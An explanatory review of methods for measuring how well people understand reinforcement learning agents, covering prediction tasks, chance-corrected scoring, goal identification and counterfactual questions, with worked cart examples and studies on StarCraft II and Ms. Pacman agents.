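# Measuring human mental models of reinforcement learning agents

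## What a mental model of a reinforcement learning agent is

A mental model of a reinforcement learning agent is a person's internal idea of how the agent works. People use it to explain what the agent has done and predict what it will do next. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through reward. The agent tries different actions, gains or loses points depending on the outcome, and over many attempts learns behaviour that scores well. These agents play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots. Anyone who tests an agent before release, works alongside it or investigates an accident needs a fair idea of how it behaves, and researchers in explainable AI create charts, pictures and texts to improve that idea. To find out whether these aids work, the researchers need instruments that measure people's mental models.

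### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step the agent is in a *state*, the situation as represented in its inputs, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a positive or negative number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

Many agents get their policy from *Q-values*. One of them is the tank that Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, put in front of 124 people. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the future reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy. The trained agent works out a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the largest. After each step of training it corrects the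 old estimate a little:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward on the tenth step counts for less than the same reward on the second.

In an invented example, a cart stands on a straight track. Two steps to its left lies a silver coin worth 5 points, and six steps to its right lies a gold coin worth 10. Picking up either coin ends the round, and γ is 0.9. The Q-value of going left is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the Q-value of going right is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the cart goes right. It would do the same if the gold coin were up to eight steps away. At nine steps, the value of going right drops to about 4.3, so the cart goes left and takes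 the silver.

### What psychologists mean by a mental model

The concept of a mental model comes from psychology and from research on how people operate machines. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2008 definition by Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman, which describes mental models as representations or expressions of how a person understands some event, process or system. Klein's group later found this definition too narrow. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, which followed a field study of eight operators who run petrochemical plants from control panels, added knowledge of how the system fails and of workarounds for those failures.

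The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird holds that people reason by building such models and running them as simulations. *What are mental models?*, an outline of his theory, uses it to predict that people are slower and make more errors when they must keep several alternative models in mind. It also predicts that when people simulate a sequence of events, the inference takes longer the later the critical event comes. The second prediction is directly relevant to agents whose actions bring rewards many steps later.

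Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched people use calculators, text editors and other devices, and found their mental models incomplete and unstable. People forget details, mix up similar devices, and have little ability to "run" a model in their heads. Norman argues that a mental model need not be technically accurate but must be functional, and that its purpose is to let a person understand and anticipate the system. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models by that purpose, as the mechanisms people use to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do. They admit that even this definition does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general, and that the concept's value may be marginal. The functional definition is still the most convenient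 for measurement, because researchers can ask people to describe, explain and predict.

A person may also have more than one mental model of the same thing. According to a report from the National Academies Press, someone who designed a system and later used it may have two fairly separate understandings of it. The understanding a person uses for routine work may also differ from the one they use when something breaks. So which model a researcher observes depends partly on the task they set.

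### Why researchers can only infer it

In Norman's notation, t is the system, M(t) is a person's mental model of it, and C(M(t)) is a researcher's conceptualisation of that mental model, which he calls "a model of a model". Researchers cannot observe M(t) directly, so they infer it from what people do and say, both of which give incomplete evidence.

Behaviour alone cannot establish a person's mental model, because different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. Norman's calculator users pressed the clear button several times before each problem, whether or not their machine needed clearing. An onlooker could conclude that they believed one press was not enough. Some did give reasons like that when they talked, but others, who pressed the enter key twice, called it a superstition and knew that the extra press did nothing. Rouse and Morris argue that performance data have the same limitation.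 Even if a researcher assumes that a person has a particular flawed model of a system and correctly predicts their scores from it, the assumption may be wrong, since countless other flawed models might produce the same scores.

Verbal reports can also be inaccurate. Rouse and Morris cite air traffic controllers who had trouble putting their "picture" of the traffic into words, and plant operators whose accounts of what they would do differed from what they did. A person who thinks in images may distort the thought by verbalising it, and may give the answer that the questioner seems to expect. Rouse and Morris conclude that the black box of human mental models will never be completely transparent. *Measures for explainable AI* is more optimistic. It argues that people cannot tell a researcher everything, but can convey how they understand a system if a well-structured task guides their reflection,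 and that there is evidence that different methods can converge. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher can learn a good deal about a mental model without being able to check the result against the model itself.

### What a person may know about an agent

*Measures for explainable AI* lists ten questions that users ask about an AI system, including "What will it do next?", "How does it work?" and "What would it have done if x were different?" A user who can answer one of these may not be able to answer the others, as the cart example shows.

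Ana watches ten rounds with the gold coin six steps to the right. The cart goes right every time, and she soon predicts every move. But she is wrong about its goal, because she thinks it is heading for the right-hand end of the track and that the coins are decoration. Ben has read the list of rewards, so he knows that the goal is coins, with gold worth double. When the gold is nine steps away, he predicts that the cart will go right, but it goes left. Carla has seen dozens of layouts and has worked out that the cart doesn't go for gold more than eight steps away, which she attributes to a weak battery. She can predict what the cart will do when the gold moves, but she doesn't know how it computes the choice, so she is wrong when the silver coin is moved to three steps away and the cart goes nine steps for gold. A programmer who knew the formula for Q-values but not the coins' values or the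 discount factor would predict the cart's moves no better than any of them.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish between knowing an agent's next action, its overall goal, and what change in the situation would make it act differently. They place the sub-goal, which is what the agent is working towards over its next few moves, between the next action and the goal. In their example, an agent controls a soldier in a small grid world with villagers and skeletons. Its next action is to step north, its sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its goal is to protect a villager. Sub-goals are the hardest of these to test, because Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for establishing an agent's "true" sub-goal.

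A correct prediction of an agent's move can rest on a wrong reason. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores machine-written explanations of agents separately on the predicted action and the intent behind it. In one case, an engineer on a search-and-rescue map follows a policy that prioritizes clearing rubble. The explanation "The engineer will move south to get closer to the room with rubble" is correct on both. "The engineer will move south to get closer to an unexplored room" predicts the same move but gets the intent wrong.

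### Why these agents are hard to model

Gyevnar and Towers note that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who understood each action separately might still struggle to see the larger plan. Norman's remark about people's limited ability to run their mental models applies well here, because people would have to run their models many steps ahead to anticipate such an agent.

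People also assume that an agent has sensible goals, but its goal is whatever its reward function rewards. Researchers can change that function to train an agent to do things no human player would attempt. For example, one candidate goal that Gyevnar and Towers suggest for their soldier is to die as soon as possible.

Training can leave an agent with oddities that hardly show in its behavior. Anderson and colleagues' tank had learned to attack enemies and seemed never to fire on a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet its Q-values included a large expected penalty for damage to friends, in many cases even for actions that attacked enemies. This happened because the tank was trained with SARSA, which uses the correction formula above. During training, the tank occasionally took random actions to explore, and some of them hit friends. SARSA estimates the value of the policy with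 those random actions included, and the estimates did not change when the random actions stopped after training. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia", and only eight of their 124 participants showed any sign of understanding it.

Someone who only watches the agent may never see such a flaw. Suppose the cart's track runs past a hole on the right, and random lurches sometimes tipped the cart into it during training, so that the value of going right carries a leftover penalty of 0.3. When the gold is six steps away, the cart still goes right, since 5.6 beats 4.5. When the gold is eight steps away, going right was better by less than 0.3 before the penalty, so the cart now turns left. People watching would see it act sensibly in nearly every round and turn left for no apparent reason in a few.

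### Explanations, and what they are supposed to achieve

An explanation, in this research, is any material that researchers show people to help them understand the agent. Four kinds recur:

- A *saliency map* marks the parts of the agent's input that most affected its choice. Anderson and colleagues made theirs by altering one object in the game at a time and colouring it more brightly the more the Q-value changed.
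- *Reward bars* split the Q-value of each action into kinds of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, with one bar for each. The bars for an action add up to its Q-value.
- A *video summary* shows clips of the agent at selected moments, for instance those in which its choice matters most.
- *Sentences* state in plain words what the agent is doing or why.

Explanation methods do not all convey the same kind of knowledge about an agent. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares four methods on agents that play the video game Ms. Pacman. Two explain the agent's future, while the other two, a saliency map and a description in words, explain only its next action.

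To find out whether any of this helps, a researcher needs an instrument that is reliable and valid. *Reliability* is how far the instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the test or another person scores it. *Validity* is how far it measures what it is meant to measure. A test that always asked Ana for the cart's next move in the same layout would be very reliable, because she would score full marks every time, but it would not show whether she knows the cart's goal. Of the several kinds of validity, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of the 2023 article, explains two that matter for questionnaires. Surface (or face) validity means that the questions plainly refer to what they are meant to measure. For example, asking people how smart they are compared with the average person has surface validity as a measure of how intelligent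 they think they are, even if their answers are biased. Construct validity means that the questions cover the different sides of the concept as a theory defines it.

In both articles, Hoffman's group describes what needs measuring as a chain. Instruction gives the user a first mental model of the system, which experience and explanations then refine. Good explanations that satisfy the user lead to a better mental model, which in turn leads to better performance with the system and appropriate trust in it. Appropriate trust includes justified mistrust. For example, a person who wants gold should rely on the cart only up to eight steps. Hoffman's group presented the chain as a hypothesis in the 2018 version, and conceded in the 2023 article that it is deficient as a psychological model for a variety of reasons.

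Any link could fail. Ben may be satisfied with the explanation that the cart goes right because gold is worth more, and still be wrong about the nine-step case. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Good performance doesn't guarantee a correct mental model either, since Ana performs flawlessly with a false idea of the goal. Hoffman and colleagues describe it as a primary hypothesis of explainable AI that a measure of performance is also a measure of the user's mental model, and they say that nobody should take it for granted. They propose comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's.

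Studies of reinforcement learning agents have handled the chain in different ways. Anderson and colleagues accept its first part as a premise, that if people find more of an agent's misbehaviours with an explanation than without one, the researcher may conclude that the explanation improved their mental models. They also collected predictions and written descriptions from every participant, which partly checks the premise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests the links separately. It randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and stated separate hypotheses about whether the explanations would help people recognise the causes of the agent's failures, increase their satisfaction, raise their trust and reduce their mental effort. This design can show satisfaction rising without any improvement in recognition.

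## Predicting the agent's next action

The most direct way to test whether someone can anticipate an agent is to stop it just before it acts and ask what it will do. This is the prediction task, which many papers call "task prediction". Formally, Gyevnar and Towers ask whether, given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E, a person can pick π(s), the agent's action in that state, from a set of possible actions. Researchers can easily check the answer by running the agent from the same state.

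### The steps of the task

1. The researcher runs the trained agent, records its actions and chooses the states to ask about. These should differ from the states that participants see in training, or a good memory would be enough.
2. Participants learn what the agent can do, usually from video clips. Some of them also get explanations. A short quiz checks that they can tell the actions apart, since nobody can predict an action they don't recognise.
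3. The researcher shows a new state, as a picture or a clip that stops before the action.
4. Participants say what the agent will do. They can also rate their confidence, which lets the researcher check calibration, and write a short reason, which helps to expose right answers that rest on wrong ideas.
5. The researcher compares the answers with the agent's real actions and works out each person's predictive accuracy.

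The choice of states affects the score more than anything else. Suppose a cart goes for gold only when the gold is at most eight steps away, but Ben thinks it always goes for gold. On a test of ten layouts, Ben scores 80% if the gold is within that range in eight of them and 50% if it is within range in only five, even though his mental model is the same.

### Chance level

A person who picks at random among k options gets 1/k of the questions right on average. This is the chance level, which is 50% for the cart and 25% for a test with four options. A score of 60% is therefore much more impressive on four-option questions than on the cart. To put both on one scale, a researcher can calculate

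corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The numerator is the score minus chance, and the denominator is the maximum score minus chance. Random guessing gives 0 on average, and perfect prediction gives 1. A score of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four. People can score below 0, for instance if they hold a consistent but wrong idea of the agent. The formula is based on the simplifying assumption that people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options. Someone who can rule out one option in four and guesses among the rest will average 33%, or 0.11 after correction, without ever knowing an answer.

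Luck also matters in a short test. Suppose a participant answers 16 questions with four options each. A guesser gets 4 right on average, and the probability of exactly r right answers is C(16, r) × (1/4)^r × (3/4)^(16−r), where C(16, r) is the number of ways to choose r questions out of 16. The probability of guessing 7 or more right is about 8%, and of guessing 8 or more right about 2.7%. So a participant needs 8 right answers to score significantly above chance at the 5% level. Someone who knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will average 6.4 and will usually score below 8.

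A group's average needs a much smaller margin above chance than one person's score does to be evidence against guessing. If 30 people each answered 16 questions by guessing, an average of 29% across the 480 answers would already be surprising. A study can therefore show that an explanation helps on average while revealing little about any one person's mental model.

### The StarCraft II study

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) used the task to test explanations of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army and destroying the enemy's. The study recruited 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and split them evenly into four groups. One group watched the agent without any explanation. Another got "relevant variable" explanations, which name a quantity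 that the action is likely to increase. The other two got explanations from a causal graph, a diagram of how actions change quantities in the game and how those lead to reward, with one group getting an abstract graph and the other a more detailed one. For example, if a participant asked why the agent had not built barracks, the causal explanation was that it preferred to build supply depots because it needed more of them to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

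Participants first learned to tell the agent's actions apart. They then watched five 15-second clips, asked as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked, and rated the explanations after each clip. For the test, they watched eight new 10-second clips and chose a description of what the agent would do next, or answered "I don't know". Participants could explain four clips with a causal chain from the training, but with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour, which they could work out by combining chains. Finally, participants rated their trust in the agent.

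A right answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Mean points | Share right | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, abstract | 10.90 | 68% | 0.52 |
| Causal graph, detailed | 10.20 | 63% | 0.45 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% | 0.34 |
| None | 8.53 | 53% | 0.29 |

The shares come from a second scoring by Madumal and colleagues that gave no points for "I don't know", and the corrected figures assume three possible actions per question. The group with the abstract graph did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed graph did not do significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.097). Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really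 differ. Participants did slightly worse on new behaviour than on familiar behaviour.

People's ratings only partly matched their scores. The group with the abstract graph rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variables group rated its own. But its ratings of understanding were not significantly higher (p = 0.316), and no kind of explanation significantly raised trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust might need more interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player.

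Eight questions are too few to assess individuals. With three options per question, a participant needs 6 of 8 right to beat guessing at the 5% level, and the best group averaged about 5.5.

### What "I don't know" should be worth

Under the 2-1-0 scoring, a participant who answers "I don't know" to every question gets 8 points out of 16. A participant who guesses at random among k possible actions gets 16/k points on average, which is 4 points for four actions and 5.3 for three. The group without explanations scored 8.53, barely more than a participant would get by always answering "I don't know".

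This scoring also rewards caution. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 1, so participants maximise their expected points by answering only when they think p is above one half. A participant who picks the right action out of three 45% of the time knows something about the agent, but would average 7.2 points by answering every question and get 8 by answering none. The score therefore depends on willingness to answer as well as understanding, and an explanation that only made people more willing to answer could change it.

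Madumal and colleagues noticed the problem, so they scored the answers a second time. The new means of 10.90, 10.10, 8.93 and 8.47 were close to the original ones, and the difference between groups remained significant (p = 0.004). This implies that participants chose "I don't know" in only a few of their 960 answers, so the flaw had little effect on the results. A designer who wants to keep the option could make it worth 2/k points, the average score for a guess.

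The number of possible actions matters more for this study, because if there were only two, chance would be 50% and the group without explanations would have done little better than guessing. The article describes "three selections" and an "I don't know" option, but doesn't make clear whether that option is one of the three. It probably isn't, since the follow-up study used three actions plus "I don't know".

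### The follow-up on distal explanations

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested explanations that also mention a later action which the present one makes possible. For example, the agent trains marines now so that it can attack later. The study had 90 participants and three scenarios on custom or standard StarCraft II maps: a fight, a mission to rescue a missing unit, and a building task that the participant and the agent carry out together. Every participant went through all three scenarios and all three conditions (no explanation, causal explanation, distal explanation), in combinations that gave each pairing 30 people. They answered four questions per scenario, and these are the shares of right answers:

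| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two figures for causal explanations in the fight, one in each of two comparisons. Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. In that task, participants answered "What would you do next?" by choosing their own action, and they succeeded if they chose the one that best supported the agent. This is a reasonable measure of teamwork, but it doesn't measure how well participants predict the agent, so the clearest advantage of distal explanations is not in prediction. In the two scenarios where participants did predict the agent's action, the lead of distal over causal explanations could be due to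 chance.

The result also depended on the statistical test. In the fight, participants given causal explanations scored higher than those given none, with p = 0.019 on a test that treats all 120 answers in each condition as independent. But each participant gave four of those answers, and someone who misunderstands the agent will tend to get several wrong. A t-test of the scores gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

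The study did more than most to keep out careless guesses. Participants had to pass a quiz on the agent's actions and write a reason for each prediction, and earned a 50-cent bonus for each point above 10 out of 12. The researchers excluded 16 people who failed the quiz, answered too fast or wrote gibberish.

### Experiential Explanations and other small tests

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 81 people to predict whether an agent, a red triangle on a small grid, would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. After each participant answered the first question, the researchers chose the dangerous shapes so that the answer was wrong, which gave everyone a mistake to correct. The same shapes stayed dangerous for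 two more questions, and only those two counted.

After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. One group also got an "experiential" explanation, for example that the route down passes near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer. A second group got a heat map of the agent's expected rewards, a third got the average Q-values of the two routes, and a fourth got nothing more.

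With experiential explanations, 90% of people (19 of 21) got the first scored question right and 95% (20 of 21) the second. Without explanations, 75% (15 of 20) got the first right and 70% (14 of 20) the second. The heat map and Q-value groups, also about 20 people each, scored 79% and 81% respectively on both questions. Corrected for the 50% chance level, the scores are 0.81 and 0.90 with experiential explanations, and 0.50 and 0.40 without. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that people did significantly better with experiential explanations than with no explanation, but not significantly better than with the heat map or the Q-values.

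Someone guessing would get both scored questions right one time in four, so the test can't show whether a particular person understood the agent. Both questions also depend on knowing which shapes are dangerous, and the experiential explanation states this outright. The high scores therefore mainly show that people read that statement, believed it and applied it to a new layout. That is useful to know about an explanation, but the questions test only a small part of what there is to know about even this simple agent.

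Recent studies have also asked few questions. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tested eight strategy-game experts, each with more than seven years of experience. The experts saw a state in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. Each expert answered questions both with and without a causal graph of the situation, and the questions differed between the two conditions. The experts got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory and warn that the study was too small for statistical comparison. The conditions also differed in whether experts could review earlier states. Without the graph, they could look back and see which features had influenced the agent, but with it they could not go back. Anderson and colleagues, by comparison, asked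 for predictions at 14 decision points in their tank game.

### Easy states

When the agent's move is obvious in most test states, everybody scores high and an explanation has little room to help. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case in which one of the agents trained to play Ms. Pacman took the same action throughout. Qian and colleagues dismissed this agent's results as uninformative, since any simplified copy would match it. A person could likewise predict its actions perfectly after watching it for a few seconds.

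Milder imbalances between actions are harder to notice. If the cart goes right in eight layouts out of ten, a participant who always answers "right" scores 80%, or 0.6 after the usual correction, without looking at the coins. The share of the most common action is a fairer baseline. Replacing 1/k with 80% in the formula lowers this participant's corrected accuracy to 0, and Ben's as well.

Designers can balance the test so that each action is right about equally often. They can also pick states where plausible ideas about the agent lead to different predictions. For example, a layout with the gold nine steps away can separate Ben from someone who knows how the cart discounts later rewards, while one with the gold six steps away can't. But such a test no longer shows how often people would be right in everyday use. If the gold is nearly always close, Ben will predict the cart well on most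 days. To measure both understanding and everyday accuracy, researchers can include a random sample of states and a set of hard ones, and report the two scores separately.

### People who predict what they would do themselves

A participant who knows nothing about an agent can still predict its next action by asking, "What would I do here?" If the agent plays sensibly, many of these predictions will be right, and the score will overstate how well the participant understands the agent. If the agent has learned something odd, the same habit produces errors. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that common sense may have affected people's answers, particularly in the fight and rescue tasks. In the rescue task, people got 62% right without any explanation, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They had also watched clips of the agent, so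 it is unclear how much of their accuracy came from common sense.

One remedy is to disguise the environment. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people the policies of two robots, then tested their predictions in environments they had not seen. One robot was a taxi that delivers a package on a small grid, gaining reward at recharge stations and losing it in mud. The researchers drew the mud as yellow squares and the recharge stations as green hexagons, so that participants would have to learn from the robot's behaviour that it avoids the squares and seeks the hexagons. Alabdulkarim and colleagues list similar replacements for a game like Minecraft, such as rocks for trees and ducks for zombies. Disguising the environment makes the score a better measure of what people learned in the study, but a worse guide to how well they would predict a real taxi's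 actions, because they would already know what mud is.

A second safeguard is to include a group that gets no explanations, because common sense helps that group as much as the others. Researchers can also check whether background knowledge goes with higher scores. Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between scores and self-rated StarCraft experience (p = 0.45), and there was none in the follow-up either (p = 0.13). But this only covers experience of the game, not general common sense. A more direct check would be to ask participants what they would do, as well as what they expect the agent to do. If someone's predictions keep matching their own moves in states where the agent does something else, they are probably predicting their own behavior.

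### Explanations that contain the answer

Some explanations state the next action or let the reader look it up. If participants can see such an explanation during the test, their accuracy measures how well they read it. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action, and asked them to use it to work out which of nine actions to expect in each of four Ms. Pacman states. The tree imitates the trained agent, and its questions are about 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one example, the reader checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. A reader could follow these steps correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pacman is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost.

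Qian and colleagues also scored the answers against the tree, which only approximates the agent. In another of their games, a lunar-landing simulation that the participants did not play, the tree chose the same action as one agent in 78% of states. Someone who followed that tree perfectly would predict the agent's action correctly in only 78% of states.

The usual remedy is to show explanations during training, then take them away and ask about new states, as in the StarCraft II study. The score then also depends on how much people remember, which seems acceptable if the aim is to measure a mental model. Gyevnar and Towers object that next-action tests rule out explanations that include the next action, even though some explanations need to include it or benefit from doing so. They suggest recording how long people take to answer, but note that the times are very noisy. For a tree that people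 consult during the test, time may be more informative than accuracy, since slow right answers suggest that the tree is hard to use.

### Large action sets and free answers

The StarCraft II agent had only four actions. Ms. Pacman has nine, the Atari game Road Runner has 18, and a simulated walking robot can apply any amount of force within a range, so its options can't all be listed. Gyevnar and Towers suggest showing participants a subset of the actions. The score then depends heavily on which wrong options are included. If three of four options are absurd, a participant who knows nothing about the agent can pick the right one, and the formula, with k set to 4, gives a perfect score. If the wrong options are the actions with the next-highest Q-values, the question is much harder, and perhaps unfair when the agent rated two actions almost equally. Explanations can be compared safely only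 if every group gets the same options.

Participants can instead answer in their own words. They get no hints from a list, and a lucky guess is much less likely. But there is no 1/k chance rate to correct for, and the researcher has to decide whether "it will go and defend" counts as a correct prediction of a move north. Two people should score the answers independently to check that they agree. Gyevnar and Towers also mention having participants carry out the predicted move in an interactive copy of the environment. Scoring is then automatic, though the available controls still limit the choice. For continuous actions, a researcher could score how far the predicted force or direction is from the real one, or divide the range into a few bands and treat these as options.

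Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking participants to predict the agent's next several actions, or the action it considers worst. Longer sequences are harder to guess by chance: with five possible actions there are 125 sequences of three, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. But scoring becomes awkward after a mistake, because a participant who gets the first action wrong is predicting the second from a situation the agent never reached.

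Correctly predicting several of an agent's steps doesn't show that someone knows its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people who got explanations focused on the agent's next action were the worst at identifying its goal, with accuracies of 28.7% and 22.5% for the two such methods.

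## Identifying the agent's goal and predicting it in changed situations

The difference between predicting an agent's steps and knowing its goal matters more as tasks get longer. One of the Ms. Pacman agents that Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained in *GANterfactual-RL* survived for about 6,490 steps per game on average. A left turn at a junction could fit an agent that collects pills, one that hunts ghosts or one that runs away from them, so predicting that turn correctly doesn't show that a person knows the agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers therefore think that predicting the next action has little explanatory value in long tasks. They list several alternatives, all of which score what people do instead of asking for their opinions.

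### Alternatives to next-action prediction

The questions in this table are about the soldier in Gyevnar and Towers' grid world.

| Measure | Question | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal prediction | Is its goal to protect the villager, only to kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible? | Easy to score, and robust to changes in the environment | Needs several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
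| Sub-goal prediction | Will it cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of it or go to the skeletons' cave? | Explains a lot about long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual question | Would it act differently if the nearest skeleton were gone, or if the villager stood elsewhere? | Easy to verify in any environment | Finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computing |
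| Time taken | How long does the person need to answer? | Easy to record | Very noisy |

Each measure also limits which explanations a researcher can test with it. Goal prediction is pointless if the explanation states the goal. Counterfactual questions are a poor test of counterfactual explanations, which usually show the change that the question asks for. Sub-goal prediction is less restrictive, because an explanation can mention the agent's next action or final goal without giving away the sub-goal.

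In a counterfactual question, participants look for a changed state s′ in which the agent either acts differently than in the original state s, so that π(s′) ≠ π(s), or takes a particular action A, so that π(s′) = A. They either pick the state that differs least from the original out of a given set, or edit the state themselves in interactive software.

In the earlier cart example, the gold coin is eight steps to the right, the silver coin is two steps to the left, and the cart goes right. Suppose people are asked for the smallest change that would send it left. Moving the gold one step further away would work, because nine steps is too far. So would moving the silver one step closer, which raises the value of going left to 5, above the 4.8 for going right. Ben, who thinks the cart always goes for gold, would say that no such change exists. Carla, who blames a weak battery, would move the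 gold and never think of the silver. The question therefore separates both of them from someone who understands how the cart weighs the coins. Scoring can be difficult, because a fair marker has to accept every change that ties for the smallest. Here there are only two, but in a video game a researcher might have to search a huge number of altered screens to find them all.

Recording time alongside the other measures lets researchers check whether right answers come faster than wrong ones. For people who work in a team with an agent, Gyevnar and Towers add two measures, the team's score on its task and the number of conflicts, such as partners attempting the same job or blocking each other's way. The score is easy to record, but a team can score well without any explanation. Conflicts are a practical problem for real teams, but they are hard to count.

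### How researchers know the agent's goal

Researchers can check a predicted action by running the agent, but they cannot read a goal off a trained neural network, so they set the goal themselves. They write several reward functions for one environment, train a separate agent on each, and treat each agent's reward function as its correct goal. Participants watch an agent, with or without an explanation, and pick its goal from a list of plain-language descriptions. Gyevnar and Towers specify that the reward functions should not overlap, and *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* uses four goals selected to produce visibly different behaviour.

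Besides having people pick such an agent's goal from a list, researchers have asked them to name the objects that matter most to the agent, rank the rewards by importance, and choose the best agent for a job. Three such studies used Ms. Pacman, a game in which Pacman eats pills in a maze for 10 points each while ghosts chase it. A power pill earns 50 points and briefly turns the ghosts blue. While they are blue, Pacman can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession.

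### Video summaries and saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three Pacman agents. The regular agent learned from the game's points. The power pill agent was rewarded only for power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent got the normal points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The study's 133 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw five short clips of each agent. Half saw clips around randomly sampled moments, which mostly showed common situations. The other half saw highlights, for which an algorithm selected moments with a large gap between the best and second-best Q-values and skipped any that resembled one already chosen. In each half, some participants also saw a saliency map as a green overlay on the video, which made four groups.

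For each agent, participants described its strategy in writing and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, out of Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers had scored every object for every agent before the study. A selection earned 1 point if the object was tied to the agent's particular goal, lost half a point if it was related to the agent's reward but not its focus, and lost 1 point if it was unrelated to the reward. Pacman always earned 1 point because all three agents rely on its position. Participants then saw the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus if they picked the higher scorer.

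| Group | Object score, total for three agents | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction with the object task, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Highlights | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Highlights with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Highlights significantly raised the object score both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also raised satisfaction with the object task (p = 0.021 and p = 0.035, respectively). In the choice between agents, where guessing would be right half the time, highlights helped significantly only without saliency maps (p = 0.014). Saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure. Their effects were closest to significance in the choice between agents with random clips (p = 0.062) and in the written descriptions with highlights, which scored 2.13 with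 the maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088).

The written answers help explain this. People who saw saliency maps were more likely to notice that the agents attended mostly to the area around Pacman, while people who saw highlights were more likely to name the agent's goal. Noticing where the agents attended earned little credit in the object task, because anyone could tick Pacman without knowing why it mattered. Most participants who had saliency maps didn't mention them when justifying their answers.

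Confidence hardly differed between the groups, except that people who saw highlights without saliency maps were slightly more confident about the agents' strategies. They also gave the most justifications that the coder classed as unjustified or unrelated, with an average of 0.66 per person over the three agents, against 0.38 in the next highest group. Huber and colleagues treat this pattern as something to follow up, and it did not recur when people chose between agents.

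### Counterfactual pictures

Huber and colleagues (2023) tested a different type of explanation, the counterfactual picture, with a stricter version of the object task. A counterfactual picture shows the current screen with small changes that should make the agent choose a different action. If Pacman takes a detour, for instance, a picture without the ghost might show it going straight to the pill, which suggests that the ghost caused the detour. Participants moved a slider to morph the real screen into the altered one.

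The study again used three agents, one trained on the game's default reward, one rewarded only for power pills, and one given a small reward for every step it stayed alive. Participants saw five important moments for each agent, with the agent's action in each, and selected up to two objects from the same list of six. They earned a point for an agent only if they selected its one key object and nothing else except Pacman, so the maximum score was 3. Someone who selected one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6.

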